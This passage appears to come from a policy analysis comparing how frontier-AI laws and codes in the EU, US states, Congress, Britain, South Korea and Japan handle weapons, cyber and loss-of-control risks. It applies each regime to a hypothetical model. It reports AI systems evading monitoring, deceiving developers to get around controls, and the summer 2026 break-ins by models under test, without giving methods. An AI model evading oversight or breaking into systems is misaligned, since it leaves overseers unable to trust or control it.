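If the company behind the example model signs the safety chapter, it must treat all four specified risks as systemic. These include harmful manipulation, which, as far as anyone knows, the company has not tested for. With $600 million in yearly revenue, the company is also too large for the simplified reporting.

The model's help to a novice with a biological weapon counts as a CBRN risk if it significantly lowers the barriers, and possibly even if it does not. The company must test a version with as few safeguards as possible, bring in outside evaluators and report how much the safeguards reduce the risk. It doesn't have the data to calculate expected deaths, but it can rate the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high" and still follow the Code.

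The model's skill at finding software flaws clearly belongs in the cyber offence assessment, since automated discovery of flaws is one of the Code's examples. The company still has to find out whether the model can help with a large-scale, sophisticated attack.

The occasional evasion of monitoring is evidence of a possible loss of control. It also makes the other results less trustworthy, so the company needs a wider safety margin for biology and cyber offence too. Under the Code, evasion that could have led to a serious incident is a "near miss" even if nobody was harmed, and the company may have to reassess its framework and update any report it has already filed.

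The company then sets its tiers. It might put a model in the first tier if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known agent, and in the second if a novice could complete the whole process with its guidance. The company could decide that a first-tier model is acceptable if filters block dangerous questions and only vetted customers can use it for biology. The example model would then go on sale. A more cautious developer with the same test results could decide that the first tier is already too much, and would have to stop. Both would have followed the Code if each could justify its choice.

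The AI Office would receive the first company's reasons by the day of release and could dispute them afterwards. It might ask the company why the filters are good enough, or run its own evaluation of the model. If it found a breach of Article 55, the fine could reach about $18 million, since 3% of the company's turnover and the fixed limit of €15 million are roughly equal. A company that expects to earn far more than that from an early release may care more about the Commission's power to take the model off the market.

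## How American law took up the same categories

On 30 October 2023, the day the G7 issued the Hiroshima code, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but can impose duties on companies only under a power that Congress has granted. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make AI developers report to the government.

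### Three dangers in a presidential order

The order concerned "dual-use foundation models". Export lawyers call a product dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications, and a foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a dual-use model has at least tens of billions of parameters. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

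- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- allowing the evasion of "human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation

The order's first example extends the phrase about weapons from the White House commitments of July 2023 and adds the word "substantially". The third example is new, since the companies had mentioned self-replication but not evasion. It closely resembles the Seoul ministers' wording seven months later about models that "evade human oversight". The order also covers models whose developers have added safeguards, and the ministers similarly wanted to assess capabilities "without appropriate mitigations". The United States signed the Seoul statement, so American officials may have brought these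 ideas to Seoul, though no drafting record confirms it. If they did, the wording moved from American law into an international text before any state legislature adopted it.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty to report covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report what their red-teaming showed about biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They had promised in July to test for the same four things, listed in the same order. That part of the voluntary commitment became a duty to report in a little over three months, though the executive order did not require anyone to withhold a dangerous model.

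The duty did not last. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature had meanwhile passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm" and to be able to shut their models down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train.

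Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

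After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53. Legislators then weakened SB 53 as it progressed. An earlier version required annual outside audits from 2030, which the committee presented as one of the working group's recommendations, but the final law does not require them. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

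The table shows how the three dangers changed between the federal order and the two California texts.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Substantially lowers the barrier to CBRN weapons for non-experts | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon that causes mass casualties | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| Cyber | Enables powerful attacks through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for | A cyberattack by a model "with no meaningful human oversight" |
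| Control | Evades human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation | Acts with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it | Evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Scale | "Serious risk", with no figure | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |

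### What SB 53 means by "catastrophic risk"

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table's last row. The harm must also come from "a single incident" and from one of the causes the statute lists, according to the copy in AGORA's database (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Ten separate attacks that each killed 40 people would not meet the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

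The legislature specified how severe the harm must be in figures, but gave no figure for how likely it must be. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a model added 0.08 successful attacks a year, each killing 500 people, which is far above the threshold of 50 deaths. A court would have to decide whether one extra attack every twelve or thirteen years is a "material" risk.

The cyber wording is narrow. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network and directs it throughout, the attack seems to fall outside the definition because it has meaningful human oversight. The federal order, the G7 and the White House companies had all covered models that help human attackers. The California legislature may not have intended such a narrow rule, since it mentioned "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" in its findings, the statement of reasons at the start of the law.

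"Expert-level assistance" may also be harder to prove than the help to non-experts described in the federal order. The phrase could mean advice as good as an expert's, or help that only an expert could use. The legislature did not, however, limit the risk to non-state actors. It exempted lawful activity of the federal government but not help for a foreign state's weapons programme.

Another exemption covers information that is already available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't defend its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same information. This avoids part of the "boiling frog" problem, in which risk rises gradually because each new model is compared with those already released.

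### Who has to comply

A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the same company. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model when releasing it, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also have a safety framework. But the penalties section covers only large frontier developers, so the state cannot use it to fine smaller ones for breaching their duties.

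Lawmakers acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update these definitions. The department must consider thresholds in international standards, so a threshold that governments agree on abroad could enter California law through its recommendations.

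### A company's own rules become enforceable

The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects model weights. It must also cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

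Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for not following its own framework and seek up to $1 million per violation. For example, a company might write that it will not release a model above a certain level of biological capability until outside experts have tested the safeguards. Before SB 53, it risked some bad publicity if it broke that promise, but now it may also have to pay a penalty.

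The law still lets each company decide what to promise. It does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have, nor does it require a company to promise that it will ever stop. A framework only has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". Because vague promises are hard to break, the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove precise ones from the framework.

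A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this requirement would let a company loosen a threshold, release a model under the new threshold and publish the change weeks later, although the attorney general could argue that an unpublished threshold is no defence.

The law also gives the state no way to inspect a model. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect employees who work on safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must also send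 the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most such incidents involve actual death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

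### Did California borrow from Seoul?

In the statute's findings, California's legislators credited the governor's working group with "sound principles" and cited its report for evidence of how AI was advancing. The statute does not name the Seoul texts or any other international statement as a source, though the working group may have drawn on some of them.

California's legislators wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some were not reporting consistently enough. Many of those frameworks existed because companies had promised them in Seoul, though Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023. The Seoul commitments therefore probably influenced the California law more through what companies did afterwards than through the wording of the commitments.

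SB 53 also resembles the Seoul commitments in structure, covering thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, governance and later revisions. Its main omission is the strictest Seoul promise, to halt when a model's risk stays above the threshold. A company that copied this promise into its California framework would make it enforceable, but the law does not require it to.

### New York and Illinois

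Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York largely followed it, though its legislature had first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

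Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the entire text of New York's RAISE Act with California's law or veto it. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, describes the compromise she reached with the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. It adopted much of California's wording and kept several of New York's own provisions, but dropped the prohibition on deployment. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert.

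The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so being based in California does not exempt a company. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set their thresholds for catastrophic risk, as they must in California. Hochul's office announced a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

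New York has also given its Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This could become the most important difference between the two states. The department, which already supervises banks, might use its rules to specify what an adequate framework contains, whereas California's attorney general can only go to court after a breach.

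Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Promises as statements to consumers

A company's public promise can have legal consequences even without an AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy the agency adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company intended to deceive anyone.

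The FTC has long used this power to enforce privacy policies, even when no federal law required a company to have one. In 2014 it reached a settlement with Snapchat, which had told users that their messages disappeared, although recipients could easily save them. The FTC might treat safety frameworks the same way. If a developer says it tests before release whether each model can help with biological weapons, and it skips the test, the FTC could argue that it misled its customers.

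That argument would be harder to win than the one about Snapchat. Disappearing messages were Snapchat's main attraction, while few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's policy on self-replication. A business customer might care more. Many of the promises are also about the future, and a company that openly changes its policy, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its commitment to pause, has not necessarily lied about what it used to do. Even a successful first case usually ends in an order to stop the deception, with fines only if the company later violates it.

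In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

The subpoenas show that the FTC thinks its existing powers might apply to how companies handle dangerous models, but they are not accusations. No public record shows that the agency has formally charged either company with deception, and no court has decided whether a safety framework is a statement to consumers.

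SB 53 removes most of these difficulties in cases against the companies it covers. California does not have to show that anybody bought a product because of a false statement about catastrophic risk. A company can still defend itself by showing that its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. Under a June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", and developers can choose whether to offer the government access to them. The Congressional Research Service assesses that the order expands oversight but stops short of formal licensing.

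On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The controls include protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That risk is closer to the summer's break-ins by models under test than to the older lists of weapons and misuse.

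The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls the Accord "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Unlike the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds, the Accord has dates. In early December, the administration's AI task force gave the companies until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will therefore have auditors before there are common standards to audit against. If a company falsely claims to have met the Accord, the FTC could in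 principle treat the claim as deceptive.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The proposals have become considerably stricter since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones as they stood on 4 December. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

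| Proposal | Dangers its supporters emphasise | Who would decide how much risk is too much | Who would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | "Catastrophic risk", in the original version | Mostly developers, since there would be no binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a model | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The "most dangerous" AI development, in general terms | The regulator, which would have to approve each advanced model before release | Independent organisations |
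| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and AI that automates AI research | The government, through safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, with Trahan, a Democrat, as a cosponsor. It would have required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

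Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. Its licensing system would give the government the strongest control over releases, because a company would need permission for each one.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which several company frameworks already treat as a risk. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, including break-ins like those of the summer. Most of its measures would take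 effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately.

Jacobs said the proposed legislation aims to ensure that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That would be a clear break with SB 53, which relies almost entirely on companies' promises.

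Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), uses the three dangers from the 2023 order almost unchanged. It would give federal agencies and national laboratories six months to set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would be modeled on how the government already classifies nuclear sites and biological laboratories. The proposal is the most direct attempt in American politics to have the government turn the categories into thresholds.

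All of these plans have little time left in the current Congress. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### California's figures in a company's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies".

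The draft uses the same figures as SB 53. In California they determine which risks a company has to plan for, so a lower figure would mean more planning. In the draft they limit when the government can intervene, and the word "imminent" limits this further. If a model would probably help someone build a weapon in two years' time, a company's California framework would have to cover that risk, but the government might be unable to block the model under the draft.

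Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. The second claim depends on the government's current powers, which are unclear. Still, the draft would explicitly let the government block a model, a power that neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives a state.

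### Should federal law replace state law?

Under the US Constitution, Congress can pass laws that pre-empt, or displace, state laws. Trump argued for pre-emption in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which cannot itself cancel a state law. He argued that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that state laws sometimes regulate business beyond the state's borders.

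The complaint about bias concerns laws such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination and has little to do with biological weapons. The complaint about start-ups is also weak for frontier laws, because SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York adopted much of the same text. The argument about borders is stronger. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so a rule that changes how it trains the model in California changes the product for people in Texas, who had no vote on the rule. California made a similar argument for uniformity when it used SB 53 to stop its own cities from passing rules on catastrophic risk.

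Unlike the states, the federal government has testing laboratories and classified knowledge of weapons. This is another argument for a federal law, but it does not by itself require Congress to override state laws.

Opponents of pre-emption fear that Congress would replace state laws with something weaker or with almost nothing. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States can also act sooner than Congress. California had a law in force in January 2026, when there was no federal equivalent.

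Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still discussing a draft in September that would both allow unsafe models to be blocked and override state AI laws. By December, none of the three main bills would pre-empt stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, her Republican cosponsor, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, so support for state laws is not limited to Democrats.

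A federal minimum would leave companies with some duplicate paperwork, but states have already begun to reduce it. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, and New York has a similar provision. This approach seems a better way to handle differing state laws than removing them before a federal law has been tried.

### The example model under SB 53

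The example model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, less than a third of the threshold in California's SB 53, so it is not a frontier model under that law. Its developer has $600 million in revenue, but revenue only matters for companies that have trained a model above the threshold. If the developer has never done so, SB 53 does not require it to publish a framework or report anything, even though its own tests found that the model gave help with a biological weapon.

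The model would have fit the 2023 federal definition better, because that definition was based on dangerous abilities. But the order's reporting duty used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the company would not have had to report the model under it either.

If the company has also trained a larger model, it is a frontier developer, and SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to dangers from any of its foundation models. An employee who works on safety incidents could report the example model to the attorney general with legal protection, even though the company itself would have no duty to report it.

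Now suppose the company had used 2 × 10^26 operations and got the same test results. It would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework and follow it. By the time it released the model, it would also have to publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them.

The biological result belongs in that assessment, but it may not be a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. In the tests, the model gave meaningful help to a novice. The company could argue that this falls short of "expert-level assistance", or that the same information is in textbooks. The attorney general could reply that a novice who gets through the difficult steps has received the help an expert would have provided.

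The model's skill at finding software flaws falls under the definition only if the model might carry out an attack without meaningful human oversight, which the company has not tested. The definition does not cover helping a human hacker, but the EU's Code of Practice would require the company to assess that help.

Whether the company has to report the model's evasion of monitoring depends partly on the purpose of the test. Evasion during a test designed to provoke it is not a critical safety incident. But if the model deceived its monitors during the biology test, which had another purpose, and the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company may have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. From January, it would have 72 hours to report in New York.

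SB 53 would then let the company release the model unless its own framework prohibited it. If the framework required outside experts to approve the safeguards first, and the company released the model without that approval, the penalty could be up to $1 million. This is about 0.17% of its yearly revenue, compared with a possible 3% in the EU.

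## What Britain, South Korea, Japan and China did with the categories

Britain, South Korea, Japan and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration, and all except China signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement six months later. Only South Korea has since passed a law with safety duties specifically for frontier AI models, and its legislators left out both severe risks that ministers had agreed on in Seoul. Chinese officials have written about weapons and loss of control at some length, but only in non-binding documents.

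### Britain's unfinished promise

Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won, and two weeks later the monarch read out the new government's plans for laws in the King's Speech. These included a plan to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but Britain still has no such law.

By July 2026 the promise had become much weaker. A minister told the House of Lords that the government would "legislate where we need to" and preferred "context-specific regulation", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Under this approach, for example, a financial regulator deals with AI in banking and a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals. That is sensible for software that turns down loan applicants, but no sectoral regulator is clearly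 responsible for a general-purpose model that can help a novice build a biological weapon.

UK ministers began to consider further measures after AI systems carried out break-ins over the summer. In early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to systems that pose serious national security risks, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. A month later the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

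The government then turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and is mainly meant to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from cyberattack. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, ministers said they would explore strengthening the bill against loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The phrase "evade human oversight" also appears in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Sixteen companies had promised much the same in Seoul, but neither their promise nor his appeal was enforceable.

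Within days the government tabled a new clause for the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of how little time Parliament had to examine the clause, reports that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The government would reach developers through their customers, so a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. This is an odd way to deal with severe risk, because the power would depend on who uses a model and not on what the model can do. A developer whose model gave strong help with a pathogen might fall outside the power if no essential service relied on the model.

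Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted to go further. A UK Parliament amendment paper refers to his clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body.

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or any risk thresholds. The committee also found no statutory power to get access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. It thought the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide how much risk society accepts.

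### Testing without a statute

The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models that developers choose to give it, often before release. Two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The institute can also do research, advise ministers and work out testing methods with similar institutes abroad. But it cannot make a company hand over a model or report an incident, and a developer can release a model that the institute thinks is dangerous.

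The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended this arrangement on 6 December. Constantin reports that Reynolds rejected a new law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He thought no country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.

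Reynolds has a point about Britain's dependence on foreign developers, but there is little evidence that a law would cut off access. Smith cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must have caused its delays. The EU had one, along with stricter rules in other areas, and its figure was only four percentage points higher. Developers might be quicker to abandon Britain because it is a much smaller market than the EU, but these figures are not evidence that they leave whenever a government regulates them.

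The fear about early access is more serious, because a company may be less willing to share an unreleased model with researchers who can punish it for what they find. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving enforcement to a separate body. It could remove the risk by making access compulsory, but that would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or sales in the country.

### South Korea's three tests

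South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The Act and its Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. By then, legal safety duties on frontier AI had applied in the EU since August 2025 and in California for three weeks. Officials called South Korea's duties a world first (Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), which is true only if one counts individual countries.

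Article 32 of the Act contains the safety duties. A model falls under them only if it meets all three of the following tests, as described by Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it represents the state of the art
- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights

The decree's first figure counts the total operations used in training, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), so it is the same as the figure in California's SB 53. Eichen and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* both give it in operations "per second", which would measure a computer's speed instead.

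The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system for handling safety incidents. It sends the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT within three months of determining that the model qualifies, when the model may already be on sale. Under the ministry's guidance, the people who assess the risks must be independent of the development and marketing teams, and they update their assessment every quarter. The developer reports a safety incident within 24 hours, compared with a usual limit of 15 days in California.

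These rules differ in legal force. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which covers the drafts, describes four levels: the Act, the decree, ministry notices and guidelines. The guidelines do not bind companies, although officials will presumably use them to judge whether a company has complied.

### Did the Seoul categories enter Korean law?

Article 32 refers to "risks" in general, and the decree adds the three tests. Neither of these binding provisions mentions chemical or biological weapons, or models that evade human oversight. "Loss of control" appears only in guidance, as an example of an incident developers should watch for, alongside illegal outputs and leaks of personal data. The guidance also tells developers to look for potential misuse but does not single out weapons.

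The rule covers a model only if it meets the size test and is also capable of serious harm. But harm to "life, safety or fundamental rights" could mean almost anything from an epidemic to an unfair loan decision. The legislators used nearly the same words to define "high-impact AI", a separate class that covers uses such as hiring, student assessment and medical devices. Their list of such uses, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes the safe running of nuclear facilities, which refers to AI used inside a power station, not to help with a nuclear weapon.

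The government therefore sets the compute threshold, and the developer decides how much risk is acceptable above it. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the think tank ITIF criticised the threshold as a blunt obligation. ITIF was worried about the burden on business and would prefer regulators to look at how systems perform instead of making companies follow procedures.

The Act may also impose no duties on a company that keeps a model for its own researchers, because it defines a developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI. Several of the models behind the 2026 break-ins were unreleased.

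The penalties are small. A company that breaches Article 32 first receives an order to correct the problem, and faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it ignores the order. The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year. According to Shin & Kim, it will hold back investigations, corrective orders and fines during that period, except in cases such as loss of life or serious human rights violations. Eichen notes that the ministry still has the legal power to issue orders during the grace period, so companies cannot safely ignore the Act.

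### The example model under Korean law

The example model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, less than a third of the Korean threshold. It would probably meet the other two tests, because it is a frontier model and help with a biological weapon could plainly have widespread effects on human life. But a model has to meet all three tests, so the developer has no duties under Article 32 to assess the biological risk, reduce it or tell the ministry about it.

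Other parts of the Act would still apply if the company sold the model's services in South Korea. It would have to tell users that they are using generative AI and label what the model produces. A foreign company must also appoint a local representative if its yearly AI services revenue exceeds 10 billion won (about $7 million), as this company's almost certainly does. South Korea would not require the company to assess whether the model could help someone work with a pathogen.

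With 2 × 10^26 operations, the model would meet all three tests. Because the guidance asks developers to look for security flaws and potential misuse, the company would have to examine all three of its worrying results. It would also have to send its findings to the ministry. It might not have to report the occasional evasion of monitoring as a safety incident, because a safety incident must have a significant impact on life, safety or rights, and the evasion has so far happened only in tests. The company could then release the model if it considered its safeguards adequate. The largest fine for ignoring a corrective order would be about 0.003% of the company's revenue.

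### Japan's law of cooperation

Japan began the Hiroshima process as chair of the G7 in 2023, and it signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and the Paris Declaration of November 2026. In May 2025 its parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology. The Act set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national plan. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the Act contains no penalties for those that do not.

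Under Article 16, the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and then offer guidance and advice. The dangers listed in the Act's basic principles are crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. A terrorist's use of a model would count as crime, but the principles do not mention weapons or loss of control.

Japan uses the Hiroshima wording in guidance. Article 13 of the Act requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. In guidelines for business published in 2024, before the Act, Japanese ministries had already asked developers of advanced systems to follow the Hiroshima code. Officials therefore only recommend that developers pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) examines more than 40 documents.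 The Japanese ones are all principles, guidelines or frameworks, while most of the Chinese and Korean ones are laws or regulations.

The government has said it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, which helps explain its light approach. Guidance also influences large companies in Japan, which are often reluctant to ignore a ministry they deal with every year, but it may have less influence on a developer in California. Nearly all the strongest models come from abroad, so Japan depends heavily on foreign companies following a code that is not enforceable.

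### How the OECD checks the Hiroshima code

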